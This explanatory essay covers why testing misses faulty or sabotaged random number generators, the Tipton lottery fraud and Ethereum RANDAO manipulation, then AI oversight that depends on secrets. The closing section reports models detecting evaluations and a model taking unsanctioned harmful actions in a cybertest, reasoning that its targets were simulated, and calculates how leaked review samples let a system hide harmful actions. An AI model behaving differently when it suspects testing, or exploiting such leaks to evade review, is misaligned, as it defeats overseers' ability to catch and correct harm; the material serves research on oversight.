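An operating system that mixes several sources of randomness can protect its users from a faulty hardware source without knowing why it is faulty. Mixing protects better against accidental faults than against sabotage, because a sabotaged circuit might adjust its output to the other inputs.

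## Why did testing fail to catch these faults?

Most tests either check that a generator does its arithmetic correctly or look for patterns in its output, and neither kind can show whether somebody else could work out the same numbers. Debian's faulty generator passed OpenSSL's tests. Juniper's firewalls passed a built-in test after an intruder had changed the expected answer, and a chip design with only 32 unpredictable bits passed NIST's whole statistical suite.

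### What a statistical test measures

*A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) describes NIST's SP 800-22 suite of 15 tests, which typically run on a million bits at a time.

The simplest statistical test counts the ones in a generator's output. In a million bits, a good generator should produce about 500,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 500. The test calculates the probability that a good generator's count would be at least as far from 500,000 as the observed count, and normally rejects the sequence if that probability is below 1 percent. Any count from about 498,700 to 501,300 therefore passes. A source that gives a one 60 percent of the time would produce about 600,000 ones, which is far outside that range.

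A sequence that alternates between zero and one also passes, because exactly half its bits are ones. It fails another test, which counts runs of identical bits. The other tests in the suite check for other patterns, such as regular cycles.

### Who else could compute the numbers?

Suppose that a manufacturer picks a 128-bit key K at random and sells a generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the AES cipher:

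AES_K(1), AES_K(2), AES_K(3), …

This sequence passes every standard test because AES leaves no pattern that the tests can detect. To a buyer who doesn't know K, the sequence is as uncertain as K, which has 128 bits of entropy. But a manufacturer who kept a copy of K can compute every number in advance. To the manufacturer, each number's value has a probability of 1, so its min-entropy is −log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

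The bits are the same whether or not the manufacturer kept K. A statistical test uses only the bits, so its result is the same either way, and more tests of this kind would not help.

Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass NIST's suite even with no secret seed. He also found that none of the sample generators that come with the suite is secure, though many pass. One of them squares its last 512-bit output and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so anyone who has seen one output can calculate the next. The suite also missed a pattern in another sample generator, where a byte of the output recurs every 1,024 bytes.

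Debian's generator scrambled its pool with a hash function, so each of its possible output sequences would have looked random too. A test could have caught the fault by running the generator with every process number and checking whether any run reproduced an earlier output. But nobody would have written that test without already suspecting that the output depended on little besides the process number.

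### Examining the source instead of the output

Bassham and colleagues warned that no set of statistical tests can "absolutely certify" a generator, and that testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the study of how to break a system. People used their test suite for these purposes anyway. Saarinen cites a 2020 paper that presented the suite's results as evidence that DNA synthesis was a suitable source of random numbers, without estimating the entropy.

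Saarinen wanted NIST to withdraw the suite. NIST (2022) decided instead to revise it and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST's certification programme had already stopped using it for that purpose. The revision has been slow, and *Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) still reported imprecise constants and wrong worked examples in the 2010 edition.

Under NIST's standard for entropy sources, SP 800-90B, evaluators examine the raw noise, because even a poor source looks random once a conditioning step has scrambled its output. Developers must describe how the source works and justify why it has entropy, as Kelsey explained in a presentation on the draft. Evaluators then estimate the min-entropy from samples in several ways and use the lowest estimate.

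They also restart the source many times and compare the samples it produces just after each start. A device that always began in the same state, as many routers did, would fail this comparison.

The source must also run health tests while it is in use. Sönmez Turan and colleagues approve two for continuous use:

- The repetition count test raises an alarm if the same value comes up too many times in a row. If each sample has one bit of min-entropy, the chance that the next 20 samples all match the current one is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An alarm set at 21 identical values will therefore rarely go off by mistake.
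- The adaptive proportion test raises an alarm if one value comes up too often within a fixed number of samples.

Hill (2024) found in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that the standard's method for setting cutoffs makes the health tests likely to miss failures in most designs. Developers may choose stricter cutoffs but don't have to.

A mathematical model of the noise source would be stronger evidence than a written description, since evaluators could check whether the source behaves as the model predicts. SP 800-90B suggests such a model but does not require one. Saarinen notes that evaluations under the German government's scheme commonly require one, and NIST plans to emphasize models more in later revisions.

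### What the current standards require

SP 800-90B, published in 2018, is one of three standards that work together. Another, SP 800-90A, specifies the approved pseudorandom generators. Its current edition dates from 2015 and dropped Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST announced a revision that will add a new design in its *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025), and was still working on the revision in April 2026, according to a conference listing, ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026).

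SP 800-90C, which completed the series in September 2025, explains how to join the parts. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, require every generator to combine an algorithm from SP 800-90A with a source of randomness that has passed validation. They allow four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the randomness comes from | Can it take a fresh seed? |
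|---|---|---|
| RBG1 | Another validated generator, once, over a physically secure channel | No |
| RBG2 | Its own entropy source | Yes, if the developer includes the feature |
| RBG3 | Its own physical source, which supplies as much entropy as there are bits in the output | Yes |
| RBGC | A tree of generators on one computer, all seeded from a common root | Yes |

RBG1 suits a cheap device that has no entropy source. The device could receive its seed at the factory, as Heninger and colleagues had recommended for routers.

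The standard uses "shall" for requirements that a laboratory can test and "must" for requirements it may be unable to test, such as those a system administrator has to meet. A product can therefore pass every laboratory test and still be insecure because someone set it up wrongly, as happened with Taiwan's identity cards.

### Taiwan's identity cards

Taiwan issues smart cards that citizens use to file taxes and deal with government offices online. Each card generates its own RSA keys, and the government publishes the public keys in a directory. In March 2012, researchers downloaded more than two million different 1024-bit public keys from it. They worked out the private keys for 184 of them, as they report in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013).

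Shared primes exposed 103 of these keys. One prime appeared in 46 keys. In binary, it consists of two ones, followed by 500 zeros and ten more digits. The generator had apparently produced only zeros, and the card had then set the top two bits to one and moved up to the next prime. Other primes repeated a short pattern, such as 001. After recognising these patterns, the researchers broke another 81 keys, none of which shared a prime with any other key.

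The product had two certificates. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the chip, and NIST and a Canadian agency had jointly certified the card, according to the team's website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*. Each certificate left a gap:

- The chip's certificate left it to the developer of the card's software to process the raw random bits, and nothing made the developer do so.
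- The card's certificate applied only in "FIPS mode", named after the US government standard. In this mode the software watched the generator for obvious failures and used its output only as a seed. Outside it, the card skipped those checks and made keys directly from the raw bits.

The evaluators knew the card had an unprotected mode and responded by adding a few words to the certificate. Taiwan's certificate authority later estimated that about 10,000 cards had been issued in that mode because of human error. The website reports no evidence that either certification had assessed the quality of the generator's design.

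Testing a few finished cards might not have revealed the fault. If each of the 10,000 cards made two keys, the 184 known weak keys were less than 1 percent of the total. A laboratory that generated ten keys would have had about a 9 percent chance of finding a weak one.

The authority first replaced only the cards whose keys shared primes. Bernstein and colleagues argued that it should replace every card from the same generation of hardware, because a repeated prime shows that the generator is broken. If the cards had put their serial numbers into their primes, no two keys would have shared a prime, but an attacker could still have predicted the primes. After the researchers reported more broken keys in 2013, the authority began tracing the whole faulty batch through 408 registration offices.

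### A fixed key in certified firewalls

X9.31, the generator that Juniper's firewalls were supposed to run, depends on an encryption key that never changes. Anyone who has the key and sees some of the output can work out the rest with a little guessing about the time. Schneier (2017), in *Attack on Old ANSI Random Number Generator*, recalled pointing to this potential flaw almost 20 years earlier. But NIST's descriptions of the generator did not specify how manufacturers should create the key.

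A manufacturer seeking US government certification must publish a document describing how its product handles keys. Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, read these documents for X9.31 products from 288 manufacturers. They judged 149 manufacturers safe on this point, and another 127 did not mention the key. The remaining 12 described a key fixed in the product, in phrases such as "Hard-coded in the module". The researchers called this problem DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys".

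The researchers could examine the software of only one of the 12 vendors, the firewall maker Fortinet. Two builds of its FortiOS 4 system contained the same key, a sample value that NIST had published for testing X9.31. In an internet scan, the researchers found more than 25,000 devices whose random numbers they could predict. The evidence against the other 11 vendors is weaker. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its document but could not find the source code to check. BeCrypt replied that the only fixed key in its certified module was for self-tests.

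The certificates covered whether a product calculated X9.31 correctly, and a product with a fixed key can do that. Cohney and colleagues note that nobody could have detected the fault by testing the devices from outside. The laboratories should still have noticed it in the documents. NIST told the researchers that the laboratories had a conflict of interest because manufacturers pay them, and also mentioned the skills and workload of laboratory staff.

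NIST discouraged the use of X9.31 from 2011 and removed it from the approved list in 2016. Even so, 47 percent of the generator certificates issued between 2008 and 2016 were for X9.31. Kelsey, who had helped identify the flaw in 1998, told the researchers he was surprised to learn in 2016 that products still used it.

### How the faults came to light

| Fault | Began | Became public | What exposed it |
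|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's OpenSSL | September 2006 | May 2008 | Luciano Bello noticed repeated primes by chance |
| Network devices' first keys | Unknown, before October 2011 | 2012 | Comparing keys across the internet |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | June 2006 | August 2007 (possible back door); September 2013 (evidence of intent) | Mathematical analysis, then leaked documents |
| The intruder's Q in Juniper firewalls | 2012 | December 2015 | Juniper's review of its own code, then reverse engineering |
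| Taiwan's identity cards | 2006 or later | July 2012 | Comparing keys in a public directory |
| Fixed key in FortiOS 4 | February 2009 | October 2017 | Reading certification documents, then reverse engineering |
| RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 | 2024 | October 2025 | Too many zeros under heavy load |

None of these discoveries came from a certification laboratory. In nearly every case, the people who found the fault had more information than a sample of output from one generator. They had keys from many devices, the program's code, the mathematics of the design or documents about its development. The AMD fault was an exception because it was visible in the output of a single processor.

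Public information alone was not enough to reveal these faults. Debian's source code was public for all 20 months of the fault, and manufacturers had disclosed in public certification documents that they used fixed keys. Cohney and colleagues found those keys because they knew about the 1998 warning and searched the documents for one specific mistake.

The table can include only faults that somebody found, and researchers have little to examine when a design is secret and every device has a different key.

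### What testing does catch

Testing is still useful despite these failures, because crude faults are common and simple tests catch many of them. Taiwan's authority says that later cards ran in FIPS mode, with the checks switched on. Even the most basic check that the US standard required, comparing each 16-bit output with the one before, would have caught a generator stuck at zero.

A test that compares each 16-bit block with the one before would have missed the pattern 001001001… because sixteen is not a multiple of three. Each block starts at a different point in the pattern from the one before, so the two never match. Two thirds of the bits are zeros, so an adaptive proportion test on single bits could have caught the pattern if the developer had set a strict enough alarm threshold.

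Certification also forces manufacturers to document how their products work. Cohney and colleagues needed those documents to survey 288 manufacturers, because they had no way to examine most of the software. NIST has since limited certificates to five years, to weed out old products, and has been moving towards automated testing. It also planned to make manufacturers fully responsible for the security of what they sell.

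These measures work best when the developer is honest. Sönmez Turan and colleagues state that their tests rely on the developer having made a "good-faith effort" to build a suitable source. An honest developer's description helps evaluators find mistakes, but a dishonest developer could describe a sound noise source and supply encrypted counter values in place of its samples. The statistical tests would not detect the substitution.

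## What happens when the party being checked supplies the randomness?

The rules for certifying random number generators assume that the developer wants the product to work. Eddie Tipton, who wrote software that drew winning numbers for lotteries across the United States, stood to gain if it failed on certain days. For several years, friends and relatives cashed in tickets for draws he could predict.

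### The Hot Lotto fraud

Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa organisation that helps run lotteries in three dozen states. His job included writing the random number software, which CBS News says was for games in 37 state and territorial lotteries.

A security firm had reviewed the generator that Wisconsin used and judged it legitimate. Investigators later found extra code that had been installed after the review. On three dates a year, if they fell on certain days of the week, the code replaced the random draw with an algorithm whose results Tipton could predict (NBC Chicago, *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*). On all other days the machine drew numbers normally. Schneier (2016) pointed out in *Hacking Lottery Machines* that the predictable draws began only after the audit. Evidently nobody noticed that the lottery was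 no longer running the program the firm had checked.

The authorities missed an early clue in 2006, when someone reported that Tipton's brother Tommy had $500,000 in consecutively numbered bills. Tommy said he had won $568,990 in the Colorado Lotto and had asked a friend to claim it so his wife wouldn't find out. According to the ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging payouts*, investigators did not know then that Tipton had built the computer that picked Colorado's numbers.

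The scheme was discovered through a ticket for Hot Lotto, a game shared by several states. A man in a hood bought it at a Des Moines petrol station on 23 December 2010, six days before the draw. It won a jackpot reported as either $14.3 million or $16.5 million. A New York lawyer eventually tried to claim the prize without naming the buyer, and Iowa refused to pay. The investigation stalled until a prosecutor, Rob Sand, released the station's security video. An employee of the Maine Lottery recognised the buyer's voice as that of a man who had carried out a security audit in its offices (Reader's Digest, *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*).

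A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, but the evidence that he had tampered with the draw was circumstantial. The Press Herald reported that no generator from the suspect draws seemed to have survived intact. Wisconsin then recovered the generator used for a $2 million jackpot in December 2007, for which Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes had collected $783,257. When investigators used it to recreate the draws, it produced "the very same 'winning numbers'".

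The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the 2015 conviction in June 2017. It held that prosecutors had brought the tampering charge too late and had not investigated diligently enough to qualify for an extension (Justia, *State v. Tipton*, 2017). The ruling made little practical difference, because Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge covering seven tickets in five states. That August a judge sentenced him to 25 years, although the prosecutor expected him to serve no more than five. He agreed to pay about $2.2 million in restitution, half of it to Colorado (CNNMoney, *Ex-lottery worker who rigged winnings gets 25 years in prison*, 2017).

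The lottery had a safeguard against a faulty machine. Before each Hot Lotto draw, officials flipped a coin to decide which of two computers would pick the numbers, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. A fair coin helps only if at least one computer is sound, and an appeals court found that the jury could reasonably conclude Tipton had tampered with the "computers", in the plural (Courthouse News).

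Studying the winning numbers would probably not have exposed Tipton either, since nearly all the draws were genuine. Six large payouts linked to him between 2005 and 2011 all came from draws on 23 November or 29 December, but only someone who already knew which winners were connected to him would have noticed the pattern.

### The last contributor's advantage

Tipton controlled the whole generator. Someone who supplies only part of the randomness can often steer the result too, if they see everyone else's part first.

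Suppose an inspectorate and a restaurant owner decide together whether the restaurant gets a visit this month. Each picks a whole number from 0 to 3, and there is no visit if the two numbers add up to a multiple of four. If the inspectorate picks at random and both reveal their numbers at the same time, the owner has a one-in-four chance of avoiding a visit, whatever number they pick. But an owner who sees the inspectorate's number first can always pick the number that makes the total a multiple of four, and so avoid every visit.

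Now suppose that the owner can't choose a number. A machine deals them a random one in a sealed envelope, which they may open privately. After hearing the inspectorate's number, the owner must either reveal their own or say that they have lost the envelope, in which case the inspectorate's number counts alone. This looks much safer, but the owner still gets to pick the better of two results. Each has a 75 percent chance of meaning a visit, so the chance that both do is 0.75², or about 56 percent. The owner's chance of escaping has risen from 25 percent to:

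1 − 0.75² = 43.75%

The number of results to choose from doubles with every additional envelope that the owner can reveal or withhold:

| Envelopes the owner controls | Results to choose from | Chance of getting a one-in-four outcome | Chance of getting a one-in-1,000 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 44% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 90% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 99% | 1.6% |

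Each envelope can at most double the probability of any particular outcome, so it removes at most one bit of min-entropy. A 128-bit key that loses four bits this way is still far too hard to guess, but a decision between a visit and no visit has so little entropy that four envelopes can make the outcome almost certain.

### Can a better procedure remove the advantage?

The owner's advantage comes from learning the result first and being free to stop. The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that when two parties flip a coin by exchanging messages, no protocol can completely remove this advantage. Neither party knows the result at the start, and both know it by the end. In an exchange of r rounds, at least one round must therefore improve one party's knowledge of the result by an amount on the order of 1/r. That party can stop right after that round if the likely result is unfavorable,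 and the other must then settle on a result alone. Ten times as many rounds can reduce the resulting bias by only about a factor of ten.

The theorem extends to larger groups in which half or more of the members may be dishonest. A group with a reliably honest majority can flip a fair coin, because the honest members can finish the flip when others drop out. Cleve assumed that the parties can work out their position as soon as a message arrives, so his result doesn't cover procedures that force everyone through a slow calculation.

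The theorem also doesn't rule out protection against a party whose preference everyone knows. The inspectorate knows that the owner doesn't want a visit, so it can visit whenever the owner says the envelope is lost. An owner who really has lost it gets a visit too. The rule doesn't work when nobody can tell which result a participant wants.

### When more sources make things worse

A malicious source of entropy can control part of a random number generator's output if it can read the other inputs before adding its own. This danger had already worried critics of RDRAND mixing. In February 2014 Bernstein described it in a blog post, *Entropy Attacks!*, which challenged engineers' usual assumption that adding another source can do no harm. The assumption holds for a source that is merely useless, since the others remain as good as they were. But a malicious source, like the owner who hears the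 inspectorate's number first, can try different contributions until the combined result has a property the attacker wants. Fixing four bits of the result takes only about 16 attempts on average, and a good hash function does not prevent this, because the source can run the same public calculation in advance.

In some signature schemes, a few predictable bits in every nonce can expose the private key, as the PuTTY fault showed, even though four predictable bits in the key itself would hardly matter.

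Bernstein concluded that a computer should gather enough entropy once, stretch it with a pseudorandom generator, and stop adding more, because each addition gives a malicious source another chance to attack. The usual argument for adding more is that fresh entropy lets a generator recover after an attacker has learned its internal state. Bernstein dismissed the related worry that a generator's output might weaken without new input, arguing that anyone who trusts one key to encrypt many messages safely already trusts cryptography to stretch one secret into a large amount of output.

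Under his advice, a malicious source could still influence the first seed, but it would get only one attempt. The advice suits a computer that is more likely to contain a bad component than to have its memory read by an intruder who then leaves. NIST makes the opposite trade-off in its standards, which provide for generators that take fresh seeds.

### Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum gives some of its participants the owner's choice every few minutes. Validators, who each deposit at least 32 units of the network's currency as a stake, take turns adding blocks of transactions and earn rewards for doing so. Time on the network runs in 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch and one validator assigned to each slot. RANDAO provides the randomness for the assignments, and the validators themselves provide the randomness for RANDAO:

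1. The validator whose turn it is signs the number of the current epoch with its private key and publishes the signature in its block. Only one signature is valid, so the validator cannot shop around for a convenient one. Nobody else can predict the signature, but everyone can check it.
2. The network hashes the signature and mixes the hash into a running value.
3. If the validator publishes no block, the running value stays as it was.
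4. The value at the end of the epoch determines who gets the 32 slots in the epoch after next.

The validator in the last slot can therefore calculate two sets of assignments, one with its signature and one without, and pick the set it prefers. eth2book's *Randomness*, a chapter of Ben Edgington's technical guide to Ethereum, calls this "one bit of influence". A validator that withholds its signature gives up the block and its rewards. Someone who controls the last k slots can choose from 2ᵏ sets.

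Companies and pools that run many validators sometimes get several of an epoch's final slots in a row. In *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, Wahrstätter (2023) examined an epoch in which validators of Lido, the largest pool, had all of the last eight slots. The best of the 256 possible outcomes would have given Lido 16 slots two epochs later, but it would have had to miss four of the eight. Lido's validators published all eight blocks, and the pool got seven slots. Lido consists of about 30 independent operators, so no single operator could have made the choice. For Coinbase, which ran 7 to 8 percent of validators, Wahrstätter calculated that manipulation in one week of July 2023 would have gained seven slots beyond the expected 3,528.

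### How much could a large staker gain?

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, worked out the best strategy for a staker who only withholds blocks. The staker must weigh the blocks it loses now against the slots it gains later, and consider whether a set of assignments gives it a good run of final slots, which bring further chances to manipulate.

Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025), in *Forking the RANDAO*, added a second tactic. In some positions a large staker can get the network to discard another validator's block, which removes that validator's contribution from the mix. The table shows the share of all slots that a staker could obtain if everyone else behaved honestly:

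| Share of the total stake | Withholding only (Alpturer and Weinberg) | Withholding and discarding others' blocks (Nagy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

The gains are tiny for small stakers and grow quickly for large ones. Estimates of the gains have risen as researchers have considered more strategies. A staker with 25 percent of the stake gains 3.0 percent more slots in Edgington's analysis, which uses only the last slot of each epoch. The figure rises to 4.1 percent with the best withholding strategy and 6.4 percent when the staker can also get other blocks discarded. The true maximum may be higher, because Nagy and colleagues could not prove that their strategy was the best.

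A staker might also care more about one slot than about its overall share. In *Slot a la carte*, Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) warn that stakers who foresee an especially lucrative slot could temporarily join forces to secure it. They conclude that Ethereum has to replace RANDAO.

The most recent analysis, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, October 2026), estimates what the slots are worth by modelling the profits that validators make from choosing and ordering transactions. Some of these profits might be larger for someone who controls several blocks in a row. If every block pays the same, a staker with 30 percent of the stake can raise its income by about 5 percent through withholding. If a run of five or more blocks brings a large bonus, the gain is about 10 percent. The bonus is an illustration, and the paper cites evidence that such extra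 profits are rare on Ethereum today.

Alpturer and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing the incentive. Longer epochs lower the gain under every reward scheme they tried. A fine for missing slots near the end of an epoch could make honesty the best strategy, at least for the stakes of 5 to 10 percent they examined. Like the rule about lost envelopes, the fine would also penalise honest people for accidental misses. People who run a single validator miss roughly 1 to 2 percent of their slots, but few of those misses would fall where the fine is heavy.

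### Has anyone done it?

Nagy and colleagues searched Ethereum's records from September 2022 to October 2024 and found no statistically significant sign of manipulation. They reasoned that a staker who withheld blocks on purpose would afterwards receive more slots than expected for its stake. In 80 epochs, Lido's validators missed at least one of the final slots they held. Lido later received 746 slots from those draws, compared with about 752 expected by chance. Coinbase received 222, compared with an expected 228.

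This is good evidence against routine manipulation by either of them, but it can't rule out occasional cheating. Lido's expected total has a standard deviation of 23 slots, so a dozen well-chosen misses that each gained two slots would be hard to distinguish from luck. The researchers also found two cases where Lido's validators displaced someone else's block near the end of an epoch and Lido received eight slots instead of seven. Blocks sometimes get displaced by accident, and two gains of one slot in two years don't suggest a strategy.

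Ethereum's developers have discussed the weakness since 2018 and have tolerated it. Edgington considers the randomness "good enough" for assigning duties. He calculates that a staker with less than about half the total stake cannot use one run of final slots to win longer and longer runs, and anyone with more than half could attack the network in worse ways. A function designed to be slow to compute would remove the last validator's choice, but he knew of no active plan to add one.

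That tolerance seems reasonable for Edgington's purpose. Ethereum assigns more than 200,000 slots a month, and a staker with 10 percent of the stake could increase its share by only about 2 percent. The same tolerance would be much less reasonable for a single draw with a large prize. A validator that had bought a lottery ticket might give up one block's rewards for a second chance at the jackpot. Programs that run on Ethereum can also read the RANDAO value, and both Edgington and Wahrstätter warn against relying on it for gambling.

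### Access, motive and missing records

Tipton could alter the source of the lottery's numbers and stood to gain from the results. Large Ethereum stakers are in a weaker version of the same position. Such positions are hard to eliminate, since somebody has to write a lottery's software and Ethereum was designed to run without a trusted outsider. Proving misconduct then depends largely on whether other people can recompute the draw.

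In Tipton's case, investigators could not check for tampering until Wisconsin found its old machine. Checking a computer that makes keys is harder, because it must discard the inputs it mixed together. A record of those inputs would let an investigator check for a malicious source, but it would also let a thief reconstruct the keys. This conflict doesn't arise for a lottery draw once the result is public.

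Ethereum keeps a much better record than the lotteries did. When a staker publishes all its final blocks, anyone can calculate what it would have received by withholding some of them. Nagy and colleagues used this to show that Lido's validators passed up 12,883 opportunities to receive more. But when a block is missing, the record doesn't show whether the staker withheld it or had a power cut. Nobody else can calculate the result the block would have produced either, because that depends on a signature made with the staker's private key.

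## Which parts of AI oversight depend on secrets, and how are those secrets lost?

People who check AI systems keep several kinds of secrets from them. Some are ordinary keys and passwords, which can fail just as the keys on routers and firewalls did. Others are facts, such as which transcripts a reviewer will read next or whether a request comes from a customer or a tester.

In the table, the supervised system is the AI under review, and its overseers are the people and tools that check it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a system's output so that anyone with the key can recognise the output as machine-made.

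| Form of oversight, and its secret | Who must not know | For how long | Can overseers replace it? | What a leak costs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review: which transcripts reviewers will read | The supervised system | Until it has acted and can no longer alter the record | Yes, with a new draw | Reviewers see only good behaviour |
| Undisclosed tests: that this is a test | The supervised system | Until the test ends, or for as long as overseers reuse it | Only with a test that looks different | Results describe behaviour in tests, not in real use |
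| Withheld answers | The supervised system, and anyone who might put them in its training data | As long as the test is in use | Random codes, easily; factual answers, only with new questions | Scores measure copying or memory instead of ability |
| Undisclosed monitoring rules: what sets off an alarm | The supervised system, and people who want to misuse it | As long as the rules apply | Partly, since new rules must look for the same harms | Harmful actions can stay just outside the rules |
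| Watermark keys | Anyone who wants to forge or remove a watermark | As long as anyone needs to check old output | For new output only | Nobody can rely on the watermark |
| Credentials: passwords and keys to logs, answers and controls | The supervised system | Until overseers cancel them | Yes, quickly | Whatever the credentials protected |

A leaked credential can expose several of the other secrets at once. A system that can open the answer file doesn't need to guess the answers, and one that can edit its own logs can hide its actions even if reviewers choose which entries to check perfectly at random.

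### What a leak costs a random review

Suppose that a system takes 50 harmful actions among many thousands of harmless ones. Each action has a 1 percent chance of review, and the reviewers always recognise harm when they see it. They miss any one harmful action with probability 0.99 and all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, so their chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the system knows the whole sample in advance half the time, and keeps its harmful actions out of the sample whenever it does, the chance falls to about 20 percent. If it always knows the sample in advance and does this, the chance is zero.

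Overseers could review more actions, but how much this helps depends on the kind of leak. The last column covers a system that never sees the whole sample but knows that 25 of its 50 harmful actions will not be reviewed.

| Share of actions reviewed | Sample stays secret | Whole sample leaks half the time | System knows that 25 of the 50 are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 20% | 22% |
| 2% | 64% | 32% | 40% |
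| 10% | 99% | 50% | 93% |

Doubling the review rate makes up for the partial leak, but not for a leak that exposes the whole sample half the time. When the whole sample is exposed, reviewers find nothing unless they read everything.

The reviewers can't detect the leak from their results either. If a system took 50 harmful actions every month and the sample stayed secret, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of six clean months in a row, so six clean months would be good evidence that the system was behaving well. If the system always knew the sample, every month would be clean, and the overseers would draw the same conclusion.

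### Can a model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of it, which Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025. Needham's team gathered 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones were tests.

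The answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models, each company's newest scored higher than its earlier ones. In order of release, Anthropic's three models scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89, and OpenAI's three scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83.

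These scores may not carry over to other tests. Most of the test transcripts were chats, many of them short exam-style questions that are easy to recognise. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The models were also partly responding to writing style. All six models in one experiment rated transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

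Li and colleagues also asked each model directly whether it was being tested. They treat the result as an upper limit on how often the model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model could badly distort test results even if it spots tests imperfectly. Suppose it correctly identifies 80 percent of tests and 80 percent of real requests, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If it misbehaves whenever it judges a request to be real, and only then, it will misbehave in 80 percent of real requests but only 20 percent of tests, so the tests will understate its rate of misbehavior by a factor of four.

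### Models that suspect a test

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Models now say they suspect they are being tested often enough that these cards discuss it at length. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent by the end. Anthropic reported significantly higher rates for the later Claude Sonnet 5 than for prior models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how it would be graded.

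The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how such beliefs affect models' behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated.

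Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the model's conduct. They restarted the most serious run from just before the harmful action, in a simulation with no internet access. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting that the person at risk was real and unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

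After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the action would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when left to continue, it took the action in every observed run, even with all 16 insertions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often took actions that, when asked, they said would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

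The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it wrote more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment (whether it acts as its developers and users intend). They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or through awareness of the test.

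Suspecting a test can therefore make a model behave better or worse. It tends to behave better when it thinks someone is judging its behaviour, but it may see no harm in hurting people it thinks are simulated. The belief that people were simulated often rested on poor reasoning. Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the project's owner was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants all the time. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

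Anthropic found similar reasoning in other cybersecurity incidents, where the models' instructions described a simulation but the models were connected to the real internet. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

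### Do a model's words show what it suspects?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can search this text for mentions of a test. Two kinds of evidence suggest that the search misses a lot.

The first comes from Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They looked for a pattern of internal activity that separates tests from real use by comparing how six openly available models processed 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair mentioned a real user, and the other mentioned an AI evaluator. They then tested the pattern on benchmark questions and real people's chats, and it distinguished the two in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

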